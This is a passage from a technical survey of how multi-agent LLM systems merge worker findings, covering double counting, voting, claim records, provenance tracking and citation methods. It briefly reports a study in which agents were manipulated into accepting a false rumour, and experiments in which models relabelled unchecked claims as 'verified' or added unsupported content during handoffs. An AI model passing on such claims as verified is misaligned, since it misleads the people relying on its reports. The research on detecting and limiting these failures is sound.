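An aggregator may well count three reports of one story as three separate confirmations. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had only the supplied news reports to go on. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The "note" is a statement to the model that all the reports came from one story.

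| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three wordings | Three wordings with note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 | 57 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but discounted the copies too much. It accepted 64% of the claims from a single report but none when it saw three copies with the note, although three copies of a report are no worse as evidence than one. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note also made Pro reject true claims. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim shown with the note, which is a more sensible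 response. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better.

The results for differently worded reports matter more for an aggregator, since workers usually put what they read into their own words. Pro accepted all the false claims when the three reports differed in wording, and still accepted over a third when the note described them as rewrites of one story. Metales and colleagues had three models rewrite 200 news articles, and their text-similarity detector also failed to link any of the rewrites to the originals. An aggregator can't rely on wording to recognize a shared source, so workers have to name the source with each claim.

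Telling the aggregator to count each source once seems an obvious remedy, but it can discard useful evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which two sources each produce three reports, and any single report is right 65% of the time. They then calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source should count for, in units of one independent report:

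| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Counting reports that share a source as one report is therefore right only when they are perfect copies. When the reports shared a source but erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol exactly followed the instruction to count them once, and their probability estimates moved further from the correct ones. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the correlation was 0 and helped when it was 1.

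For research workers, how much weight agreement deserves depends on which mistake is in question. If three workers separately check the registry and each reports 48 cases, their agreement is good evidence that they read the registry correctly, but no evidence that the registry's count is correct.

Workers can also draw the same wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed and accepted a false rumour more than half the time. Neither a majority vote nor a judge with access to the original material brought acceptance below 50%. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents don't mistake a repeated interpretation for separate evidence.

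### Conformity and trust between agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measures trust in other agents' reports directly, but conformity only indirectly. Conformity usually means giving up one's own view because others disagree. Most of the paper's examples of conformity are instead correlated behaviour, in which agents independently make the same choice. In one, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of a software project the same name.

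To test trust, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using only reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but it could identify the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An aggregator with an unreliable worker has a similar problem, but when workers handle separate subtasks, their reports may have little overlap to compare.

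A second experiment tested something closer to conformity. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among individual agents. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the shared facts pulled most groups towards the wrong choice. The published scores don't distinguish between agents that didn't mention a decisive fact and agents that heard it and ignored it.

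A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. This is a good reason to pass the workers' findings to one aggregator instead of having the workers discuss them and vote, at least when the findings all fit in the aggregator's context window.

Agents also seem to reach agreement more readily than people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of agents with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. The human groups ended in full agreement, whether on a right or wrong answer, 51% of the time, compared with 85% for groups of ordinary chat models and 96% for groups of reasoning models.

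### Recovering a correct minority

A majority vote can't recover a right answer that only a minority gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

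One way to find the correct minority is to compare the workers' reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each agent's reasoning into steps and merge similar steps into a tree that branches where the agents differ. At each branching point, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better-supported reasoning. The model can see how many agents took each branch, but the researchers instructed it to judge the reasoning rather than the popularity, and trained it on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong.

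The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and AMC. The "minority" columns cover problems where the most common answer was wrong but at least one agent had the right one.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
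| Model judging whole answers | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Auditing the tree | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

Majority voting by definition scores 100% when the majority is correct and 0% when only a minority is. Auditing recovers many correct minority answers but overturns a few correct majorities. On GSM8K, auditing is more accurate than voting overall as long as correct majorities are less than about 24 times as common as correct minorities. On AMC, the limit is about 10 times.

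Auditing beat voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points across four benchmarks and four multi-agent systems. It used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for the model that judged whole answers. But all the agents ran small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the advantage shrank as the agents improved. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues note that the method can't help if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. Since it picks one branch, it also doesn't suit cases like the two bleeding rates.

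Another approach gives some votes more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if models err independently, the best weight for a model with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options is

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The accurate model then outvotes two of the weaker ones, whose weights add up to 0.81.

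The accuracies are usually unknown, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from *second-order information*, meaning how each model's answers relate to the others' over many questions. One version fits the accuracies that best explain these patterns. It works without known correct answers but needs many questions with a fixed set of options, which a single research report doesn't provide.

With four models, this version raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which answer people prefer, from 89.3% to 90.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting who would drop out of a maternal health programme. The best single model did better on MMLU, at 91.0%, but identifying that model would require correct answers.

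The better weights produced a larger gain on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, raising accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. The right answer can get at most two votes on these questions, so a majority vote can succeed only by winning a tie.

Correlated errors limit how much any weighting of votes can help. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% for simulated judges that had similar error rates but voted independently. Across his datasets, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

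When all the workers agree, there is no minority answer to recover. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, no statistic of the agents' outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, so any check has to use outside information. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes such a check for medical questions. When all eight answers match, the system writes search queries for evidence against the shared answer, retrieves documents and has every model answer again with those documents in context. Each check requires one call to write the queries, one round of retrieval and eight new answers.

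## Structured aggregation: merging claims with their sources attached

In structured aggregation, workers return claim records instead of prose, so a program can detect when several of them have used the same source.

### What a claim record contains

A *claim record* stores one claim with the details a person or program needs to check it. The table shows three records from the drug example, with invented dates and quotations. The *source span* is the exact passage the claim is based on.

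| Field | Record A2 | Record B1 | Record C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 12 of 400 treated patients had major bleeding | 48 of 1,200 patients had major bleeding | The label recommends halving the dose when kidney filtration is below 30 |
| Value | 12 of 400 | 48 of 1,200 | 0.5 |
| Unit | Patients | Patients | Share of the usual dose |
| Scope | Treated trial patients; definition in A1 | Registry patients; definition in B2 | Filtration below 30 ml per minute; limit in C3 |
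| Date | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Source | Trial report | Registry report | Drug label |
| Source span | "Major bleeding occurred in 12 of 400 treated patients." | "We recorded major bleeding in 48 of 1,200 patients." | "Halve the dose if filtration is below 30 ml/min." |
| Worker | A | B | C |
| Support status | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

The scope determines what a number means, so it needs evidence too. The definitions of bleeding come from other passages in the reports, and the workers store them as separate records. Suppose worker C also found a sentence in the label that adds up the cases from both studies. The remaining records are then:

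| Record | Claim | Source span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | The trial counted only bleeding that required a transfusion | "We counted bleeding that required a transfusion." |
| B2 | The registry counted bleeding that required any treatment | "Major bleeding means bleeding that required treatment." |
| C1 | The two studies recorded 60 cases between them, each by its own definition | "The trial and the registry recorded 60 cases, using different definitions." |
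| C3 | The label has no data for filtration below 15 | "There are no data below 15 ml/min." |

Record C2 refers to C3, so a program that prints the dosing rule can also print its limit. Every record starts as "unchecked" because a worker shouldn't certify its own claim. The aggregator updates the status as it checks each record.

Published systems differ in the fields they store for each claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which judges whether agents met the requirements of a task, stores only the claim, the type of evidence and where to find it. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a protocol for AI-assisted research, also stores the class of each claim and the evidence that class requires. In its example, evidence that a system records file fingerprints is not enough to support the claim that the fingerprints make research more reproducible.

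### Merging the records step by step

The comments on the right show whether a program or a language model does each step.

```
for each record that a worker returns:
    if a required field is missing or malformed:     # program
        reject the record
    else if the span does not occur in the source:   # program
        reject the record
    else:
        convert names and units to a standard form   # program
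        add the record to the set                    # program

group records whose claims entail each other         # model
merge each group by the rule for each field          # program
flag groups with the same scope but other values     # program
compute derived claims and store their inputs        # program
fill in a table or template                          # program
    or write prose with record numbers               # model
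```

The program steps are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output and a later check can rerun them. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for verifying evaluations of agents, reran the steps for all 600 of its deterministic records and got identical results. Another 792 records involved a language model, which might have produced something different if run again, so their replay started from the model's stored text.

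**Checking the span.** The program should fetch the source itself and search it for the quoted passage, since a worker's copy may contain the worker's mistakes. Requiring a word-for-word match, as Hirsch and colleagues did, can reject a genuine quotation because of a line break. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) therefore ignores differences in spacing and capital letters. The aggregator can log rejected records, as *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does, so a developer can see what it excluded and why.

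**Standardizing names and units.** A program can convert 0.5 millilitres per second to 30 millilitres per minute with a formula, and use a list to replace a drug's brand name with its generic name. If a name isn't in the list, the program can leave it unchanged or ask a model to guess, but asking a model makes this step non-deterministic. The list must also distinguish between the tablet and injection forms of a drug.

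**Grouping equivalent claims.** Two claims are equivalent if each entails the other. "12 of 400 treated patients had major bleeding" and "Major bleeding affected 12 of the 400 patients who took the drug" are equivalent if both describe the same trial. "Some treated patients had major bleeding" follows from either sentence but doesn't entail them, so it belongs in a different group.

Cao and Dou automate this comparison to measure how claims change as agents pass them on. A small model estimates the probability that each text entails the other and the probability that they conflict. They count a pair as contradictory if the probability of conflict is at least 0.65. Otherwise, they count it as equivalent if both entailment probabilities are at least 0.30. These thresholds best matched human-reviewed labels on 145 outputs. A threshold of 0.30 may be adequate for collecting statistics, but an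 aggregator for medical findings would probably need a stricter one, since a false match would merge two different findings.

**Merging the fields.** Each type of field has its own rule:

| Field | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Source, span and worker | Keep all of them |
| Value | Keep one copy if the values are equal; otherwise keep all and flag them |
| Scope | Merge only if the scopes match |
| Date | Keep each date with its source |
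| Support status | Keep a separate status for each source |

A rule that the newest label replaces older ones should apply only to labels, because a newer study doesn't necessarily replace an older one.

**Flagging conflicts.** If one worker reports 12 cases in the trial and another reports 21, their claims end up in different groups, so the program has to find the conflict by comparing groups that have the same scope and measure the same thing. It would not flag A2 and B1, since their definitions of bleeding differ. The program can compare scopes only if the workers describe them in fixed terms. Otherwise, a model has to decide whether two scopes match.

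**Computing derived claims.** Code divides 12 by 400 and 48 by 1,200, subtracts the rates, and stores A2 and B1 as the inputs to the difference. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an automated research system in which a conclusion such as "outperforms the baseline by 5%" must similarly be traceable through recorded reasoning to the claims behind it.

Doing the arithmetic in code prevents miscalculations, but the code can still apply the wrong rule. A program that pools rates without comparing definitions would return the unsupported 3.75% every time. The pooling function should run only if the scopes match.

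**Rendering the result.** A template with gaps for the values could produce this answer:

> In the trial, 12 of 400 treated patients (3.0%) had major bleeding, counting only cases that required a transfusion (A1, A2). In the registry, 48 of 1,200 patients (4.0%) had major bleeding, counting cases that required any treatment (B1, B2). The label recommends halving the dose when kidney filtration is below 30 ml per minute (C2), but has no data below 15 (C3).

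The doctor can use the record numbers to look up the passages. The text is longer and stiffer than the synthesis, but it includes the patient counts that the synthesis left out.

### Where unsupported claims can still get in

The deterministic steps only copy, compare and calculate, so if their rules are sound, they add nothing that the records don't support. Steps that use a model may still add unsupported claims, and the records themselves may be false.

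Extraction happens before the merge, when a worker reads a source and fills in a record. The worker could write "The halved dose is safe when filtration is below 30" and attach the label's sentence about halving the dose. This record would pass the format check and the span check, since neither tests whether the passage supports the claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* therefore adds a check that depends on the type of evidence. For a stored number, it compares values, and for a written report, it judges whether the passage supports the claim, though that judgment can also be wrong.

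Requiring a quotation for every claim may not reduce hallucination much. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), a system that tied every claim to a passage of 120 characters had a hallucination rate of 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a system that reviewed its own work. With only 38 and 34 cases, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.613). The passages also supported the claims no better, perhaps because many claims were broad conclusions that a short passage can't fully support.

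Grouping can widen a claim's scope. If the model treats a rate for the trial's patients as the same as a rate for everyone on the drug, the merged record may keep the broader wording and list the trial as its source.

When a model turns structured claims into prose, it can change their content. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly write brain-imaging reports from the same statistical results. When a program set the claims but the model wrote out the numbers, the numbers overlapped by 85.0% across versions. When the program also inserted the numbers, the overlap rose to 98.0%. Even if every number is right, the model can still add a cause or a stronger conclusion in the surrounding text.

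A model can also damage a record while passing it on. Cao and Dou sent unsupported claims through chains of five small models, each of which had to return the claim with its status, source, evidence and history. In a chain of different models, the first three kept this information intact at least 99.67% of the time, but the fourth, Mistral 7B, did so only 64.6% of the time. A safer design would keep the record in the program and have the model return only the record's number.

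The structured format still preserved the wording of the claims. After five agents, 95.73% of the claims in the mixed chain were equivalent to the originals, compared with 31.33% when agents passed only text. Part of this improvement may be because copying a claim into a field is easier than summarizing it. Cao and Dou didn't test which part of the record caused the improvement.

### Why it doesn't matter which worker finishes first

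The program gives each record a key computed from its contents, including the worker and the source span. It then stores the records in a set, which holds each key only once. Combining two sets in this way is called a union, written ∪, and it follows three laws:

- A ∪ B = B ∪ A
- (A ∪ B) ∪ C = A ∪ (B ∪ C)
- A ∪ A = A

The first two laws mean that the final set is the same whichever worker finishes first. The third means that if a worker loses its connection and sends the same record again, the set doesn't gain a second copy.

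Not every way of combining results has these properties. Suppose a program combines the rates 3, 4 and 8 by averaging two of them, then averaging the result with the third. It gets 5.75 if it starts with 3 and 4, but 4.5 if it starts with 4 and 8. An LLM that updates a summary each time a worker finishes may also give different results depending on the order in which the workers finish.

A set union doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, but a program can lose this benefit if two different records get the same key and the later one overwrites the earlier one. The program should keep both and flag the conflict. Grouping can also make the result depend on order. Suppose a model matches claim X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z. If the program compares each new claim only with the first member of each group, the order X, Y, Z gives two groups, while Y, X, Z gives one.

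To avoid this, the program can wait for all the workers, compare every pair of claims, and group all claims connected by a chain of matches. The order of the claims then doesn't affect the groups, as long as the model's judgments stay the same. But this also groups X with Z, although they don't match, so the program should flag such chains for review.

### Provenance polynomials

If a source turns out to be wrong, the aggregator has to find out which claims are still supported. To do that, it needs to know whether each source supports a claim alone or only together with others, which a list of sources doesn't show. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) solved this problem for databases by using a polynomial, an expression made of sums and products, to record how each result was obtained.

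Each input record gets its own variable. A plus sign joins alternative ways to support a claim, and a multiplication sign joins records that support it only together. In the drug example, the label states directly that the two studies recorded 60 cases (C1). The same total follows from adding the trial's 12 cases (A2) to the registry's 48 (B1). The polynomial for this claim is:

C1 + A2·B1

To withdraw a source, the program sets the variables of all its records to 0. The claim survives if the result isn't 0.

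| Withdrawn source | Calculation | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | C1 + A2·B1 | The claim, with two ways to support it |
| Registry (B) | C1 + A2·0 = C1 | The claim, supported by the label |
| Registry and label (B and C) | 0 + A2·0 = 0 | Not the claim, though the trial's 12 cases remain |

If the doctor withdrew only the label, A2·B1 would remain, and the trial and registry would still support the total. A plain list of A2, B1 and C1 couldn't distinguish these cases.

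The polynomial depends on accurate information about the sources. The label probably took its total from the trial and the registry. In that case, C1 is itself A2·B1, and the full expression is A2·B1 + A2·B1, or 2·A2·B1. Withdrawing the registry now makes the expression 0, because both routes of support for the claim depend on the same two studies.

A program can evaluate the same polynomial for other purposes, such as access control. Suppose the trial and label are public but the registry is confidential. A combination of records takes the strictest level among them, so A2·B1 is confidential. A claim with alternative sources of support takes the least strict level among those alternatives, so the whole claim is public as long as the label supports it.

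Calculated values need something more. If the registry is withdrawn, the doctor may want the new total as well as the news that 60 has lost its support. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, attach provenance to the numbers inside a calculation:

A2⊗12 + B1⊗48

The symbol ⊗ pairs a record with the number it contributes. Setting B1 to 0 leaves a total of 12. Without the expression, the program might have to store a separate total for every combination of sources. For ten sources, that would be 1,024 totals, while the expression needs only ten terms.

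Amsterdamer and colleagues also explain why duplicates affect some calculations and not others. If two workers report the registry's 48 cases, the maximum is still 48, but the sum is 96. The program therefore has to detect that both records describe the same count before it adds them, even though both stay in the set.

ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, can return the polynomial for a query result, according to its documentation on PGXN. Green and colleagues' method covers database operations such as selecting, joining and combining rows. It has no rule for a language model's paraphrase, so the polynomial stays exact only if programs do the merging.

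### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

Polynomials show how a claim depends on records, but a developer may also want to know who created a record, when, and with what prompt. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general format for this kind of history. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

| Type | Meaning | Drug example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects | The trial report, record A2 or the final answer |
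| Activity | Something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities | Worker A reading the report, or the program merging records |
| Agent | Something with responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | Worker A, the orchestrator or the hospital that runs them |

An agent in PROV can be a person, an organization or software. Standard relations connect the types. For example, worker A's reading *used* the trial report, and record A2 *was generated by* that reading and *was attributed to* worker A. Worker A *acted on behalf of* the orchestrator. Different systems can use the same relations, so one program can read the history that another recorded.

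PROV also has a relation for *derivation*, which means that one entity influenced the making of another. W3C warns that an activity using one entity and producing another doesn't prove derivation. For example, a log may show that a model read seven records and wrote a sentence, but not which records the sentence depends on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for LLM agents, says that reliably tracing individual claims through long runs is an open problem, since agents paraphrase, summarize and compress evidence.

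*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents. It makes the AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent and adds activities for using a tool and calling a model. Each model call links to the prompt, the response and the model's details, such as its name and settings. Developers mark a tool's code and wrap the model in a small program, and the software records this information as the system runs.

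The researchers demonstrated PROV-AGENT with a planned system for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, simulations predict the effects of possible settings, and an agent chooses the settings for the next layer, so a bad choice can affect later layers. With PROV-AGENT, a user can trace a choice back to its prompt, response and sensor data, and forward to every later decision that used it. In the drug example, a user could do the same to find which prompt led worker C to misread the label, and which claims in the final answer were based on the mistaken record.

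In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues ran example queries on a workflow that imitated the printing system, whose live sensor link was still in development. They didn't measure how often a trace led to the real cause of an error. PROV-AGENT records what a model received and returned, but this may not show why the model produced that output.

### Citing afterwards or writing from records

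A system can look for sources after writing its answer, as Anthropic's citation pass does, or choose the evidence before writing. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) surveyed methods that cite outside sources and classified 58% as retrieving evidence before writing, 18% as looking for it afterwards, and 20% as using evidence supplied by the user or task.

The timing of citations matters, but citing early is not always better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards. *Coverage* is the share of the correct sources that appear in the answer, and *correctness* combines citation precision with recall. The figures are percentages.

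| Test | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE (questions) | 37 | 75 | 21 | 42 |
| LongBench-Cite (long texts) | 65 | 78 | 12 | 12 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97 | 99 | 27 | 26 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27 | 74 | 94 | 75 |

Citing afterwards found more of the correct sources on every test, and Saxena and colleagues recommend it as the default where errors have serious consequences. But on FEVER, citing while writing was much more accurate. Nearly all the methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. Human reviewers found fabricated or wrong sources in 37 to 41% of the cases. The model chose freely what to say in both approaches, so the study doesn't test writing from claim records.

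*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to copy relevant passages from the sources, and a program drops any passage that it can't find there. The model then groups the remaining passages into planned sentences and writes one sentence at a time from its group. The selected passages become the citations.

They compared this method with one that cites whole documents while writing, using Google's Gemini for both. For long answers to questions, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 49.8% to 78.7%, while the average length of the cited text fell from 2,153 tokens to 65. For summaries of several documents, that share fell from 88.7% to 79.5%, and the cited text shrank from 844 tokens to 93. Shorter citations are much easier to check, but they may omit context that a sentence needs.

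Fan and colleagues go further and decide what the report may claim before the model writes anything. They call this *claim-locked reporting*. A program turns statistical results into a list of claims, each with its evidence, numbers, direction and permitted strength of wording. It checks the claims for known risks and forbids or tones down those that go too far. Another program prints the numbers and tables, and the model writes only short connecting passages.

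In one study, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese people and people of normal weight. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, only 8 differences remained. A report that gave only the first number could mislead readers, even though the number is accurate. To prevent this, claim-locked reporting puts both numbers in one claim and forbids the phrase "independent obesity effect".

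Fan and colleagues compared their method with free writing, with a model that checks and rewrites its draft, and with a template whose contents a model selects. The table shows how much the numbers in repeated imaging reports overlapped, and how many reports on clinical trials reversed the direction of a result, such as calling an increase a decrease. The second column leaves out reports with no clear direction.

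| Method | Overlap of numbers | Reversed results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free writing | 32.3% | 14 of 117 |
| Writing, then checking | 15.2% | 11 of 109 |
| Template that a model fills in | 61.1% | 17 of 119 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0 of 116 |

The checking step made the numbers less consistent than they were with free writing, since the rewrite added new content. A separate automatic check gave a perfect score to a report that reversed a trial's result, because the report used numbers from the source.

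These results are good evidence for locking the claims before writing, but the test conditions were favourable. All the methods received structured results, and for the trials, human annotators had already identified the direction, so a program that copied it into the report was unlikely to reverse it. Worker agents that read web pages would have to create the records themselves, and claim-locked reporting would repeat any mistakes they made.

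### Designs that combine records with synthesis

Most research questions need some explanation that a template can't provide. Several systems therefore keep the evidence structured but let a model write the answer from it, and they differ in how much the model may decide.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives the model a lot of freedom. An analyst model reads answers from several other models and writes an intermediate document. The document lists each claim with a label for the answer or answers it came from, followed by the agreements, disagreements, calculations and named sources. A separate writer model receives only the task and this document. A reader can inspect the document, but the models in this closed-book task can't look anything up, so a named source may not contain the claim or even exist.

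*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) keeps a firmer link to the sources. Reader agents extract passages, each with an identifier computed from its page's web address. An aggregator agent removes duplicates, deals with conflicts and writes a short report for each subtask, keeping the identifiers. A writer agent then produces the final report from these short reports. The identifiers can point to the right page, but because the writer works from text that a model has already rewritten, an unsupported addition in a short report can reach the final report with a genuine identifier beside it.

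In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues have the model write references to data fields in its text. In the drug example, the model could write a reference to the value in A2 where the number should go, and a program would insert "12 of 400". The model can't mistype the number this way, but it can still refer to the wrong field or explain the right number falsely.

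*ProCARE* (2026), a system for automating studies of real-world data, checks each factual claim in two ways before adding it to the report. The claim must have a certificate that links it to evidence, such as a result, the code that produced it or a disclosed assumption. The evidence must also be of a kind that can support the claim. For example, a descriptive analysis can support a claim that two things occur together, but not that one causes the other. The system removes claims that fail or rewrites them as limitations.

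In the drug example, these tests should keep out the unsupported claim that the registry's broader definition explains its higher bleeding rate. The report to the doctor could instead list the reason for the difference as unknown.

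## What structured aggregation preserves and what it costs

Claim records should keep a finding's meaning intact as it moves between agents. Cao and Dou tested this by comparing records with plain text in their chains of five agents.

### The five-stage experiment

Cao and Dou took their claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection of 185,445 statements, and used only those that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. At each stage, a model with no memory of earlier stages had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. The agents received no new evidence, so they couldn't verify anything.

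In the text version, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the record version, each agent received and returned a claim record in JSON, a text format with named fields. The chains used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model at every stage, while mixed chains always ran Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3 in that order. Every claim went through each chain three times.

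Cao and Dou counted equivalent claims and several kinds of change. An *expanded* output entails the original and adds to it, and a *contracted* one keeps only part of the original. If neither text entails the other and they don't conflict, the claim counts as *lost*.

To measure additions, a program splits each output at sentence ends, semicolons and joined clauses. It then counts the pieces that neither the original claim nor the available evidence entails:

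unsupported share = unsupported pieces / all pieces

If the original is "The trial had 400 patients" and the output is "The trial had 400 patients and ran for two years", the share is 1/2. *Semantic drift* is a rougher measure of the distance in meaning between two texts, and is 0 when they are identical. The table shows the results after the fifth agent.

| Measure | One model, text | One model, records | Mixed, text | Mixed, records |
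| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | under 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported share | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Semantic drift | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

In the one-model text chains, only 74.7% of the claims were still equivalent after the first agent, and the next four agents together lowered that share by another 12 points. With records, 98.1% were still equivalent after the first agent. The loss at the first agent matters because a worker's finding usually passes through only one or two more agents, not five.

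The mixed text chain doesn't show that mixing models is harmful. It lost the most at Mistral's stage, where equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. At the first stage, Qwen3 kept 93.5% of claims equivalent, compared with an average of 74.7% across the five models, so the choice of model evidently matters a lot. Cao and Dou didn't vary the order, so they couldn't separate Mistral's weaknesses from the effect of coming fourth.

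The records preserved claims better than they preserved provenance. Mistral returned complete provenance in only 64.6% of its outputs. An output failed if its JSON was invalid or if the model changed the status, source, evidence or history. Granite then scored 99.93%, but the check compared its output only with its input. Therefore, at most 64.6% of the records can have kept complete provenance at every stage of the mixed chain.

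### How far this applies to merging parallel results

With records, every output in the first three stages of the mixed chain was equivalent to the original, and semantic drift was 0.000. The models were probably copying the claim into its field almost word for word. An aggregator also has to group claims and combine findings from several workers, which no agent in the chain had to do.

The instruction to write a "verified" summary may have made the text version look worse, because a model might correct a claim it believes to be false. About 10% of the outputs in the one-model text chains contradicted the original after a single stage. The evidence didn't settle these claims, so some of the corrections may have been right.

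The measurements also rely on a small entailment model. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared entailment models with larger language models on judging scientific claims. When they disagreed, the language model was right 76 to 78% of the time and the entailment model 12 to 14%. An entailment model can easily recognize a copied claim but may misjudge a paraphrase, so its errors probably counted mostly against the text version. The real difference may be smaller than measured.

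Cao and Dou didn't test the format separately from the provenance, for example by having agents return the claim alone as JSON. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) gives some evidence about format. In 493 scenarios, agents handed over facts along with markers that limited how the next agent could use them. The facts survived 94 to 99% of the time in every format, but the markers survived 73% of the time in a structured format and 28% in compressed free text. Summaries easily drop qualifications, such as the label's lack of data below 15, so a separate field seems to help most with those.

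Some of the loss is avoidable without a schema. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models and found that most of what they lost in handoffs came from summarizing earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the full history removed that loss. An aggregator could similarly write each new draft from the workers' original outputs.

*BatchDAG* (2026) tests something closer to a real aggregation task. It ran 12 business-data queries through the same system, passing either JSON or prose between steps. The answers averaged 10.9 unsupported claims with JSON and 14.9 with prose. With only 12 queries, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.107). If the difference is real, it is far smaller than the fifteenfold reduction in Cao and Dou's one-model chains.

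### Whether fixed formats harm reasoning

Models may reason less well while filling in a record's fields, which would lower quality before the merge starts. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported such a decline on maths word problems, joining the last letters of names and tracking shuffled objects. The models they tested are now old and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Stricter formats generally did more harm on these tasks but often helped on classification tasks.

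The order of the fields explains one of the worst results. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes its output in order, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the study on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. He showed that the prompts for free and structured answers differed. One told the model to use a tool without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structure on all three tasks:

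| Task | Free text | Structured output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths word problems | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
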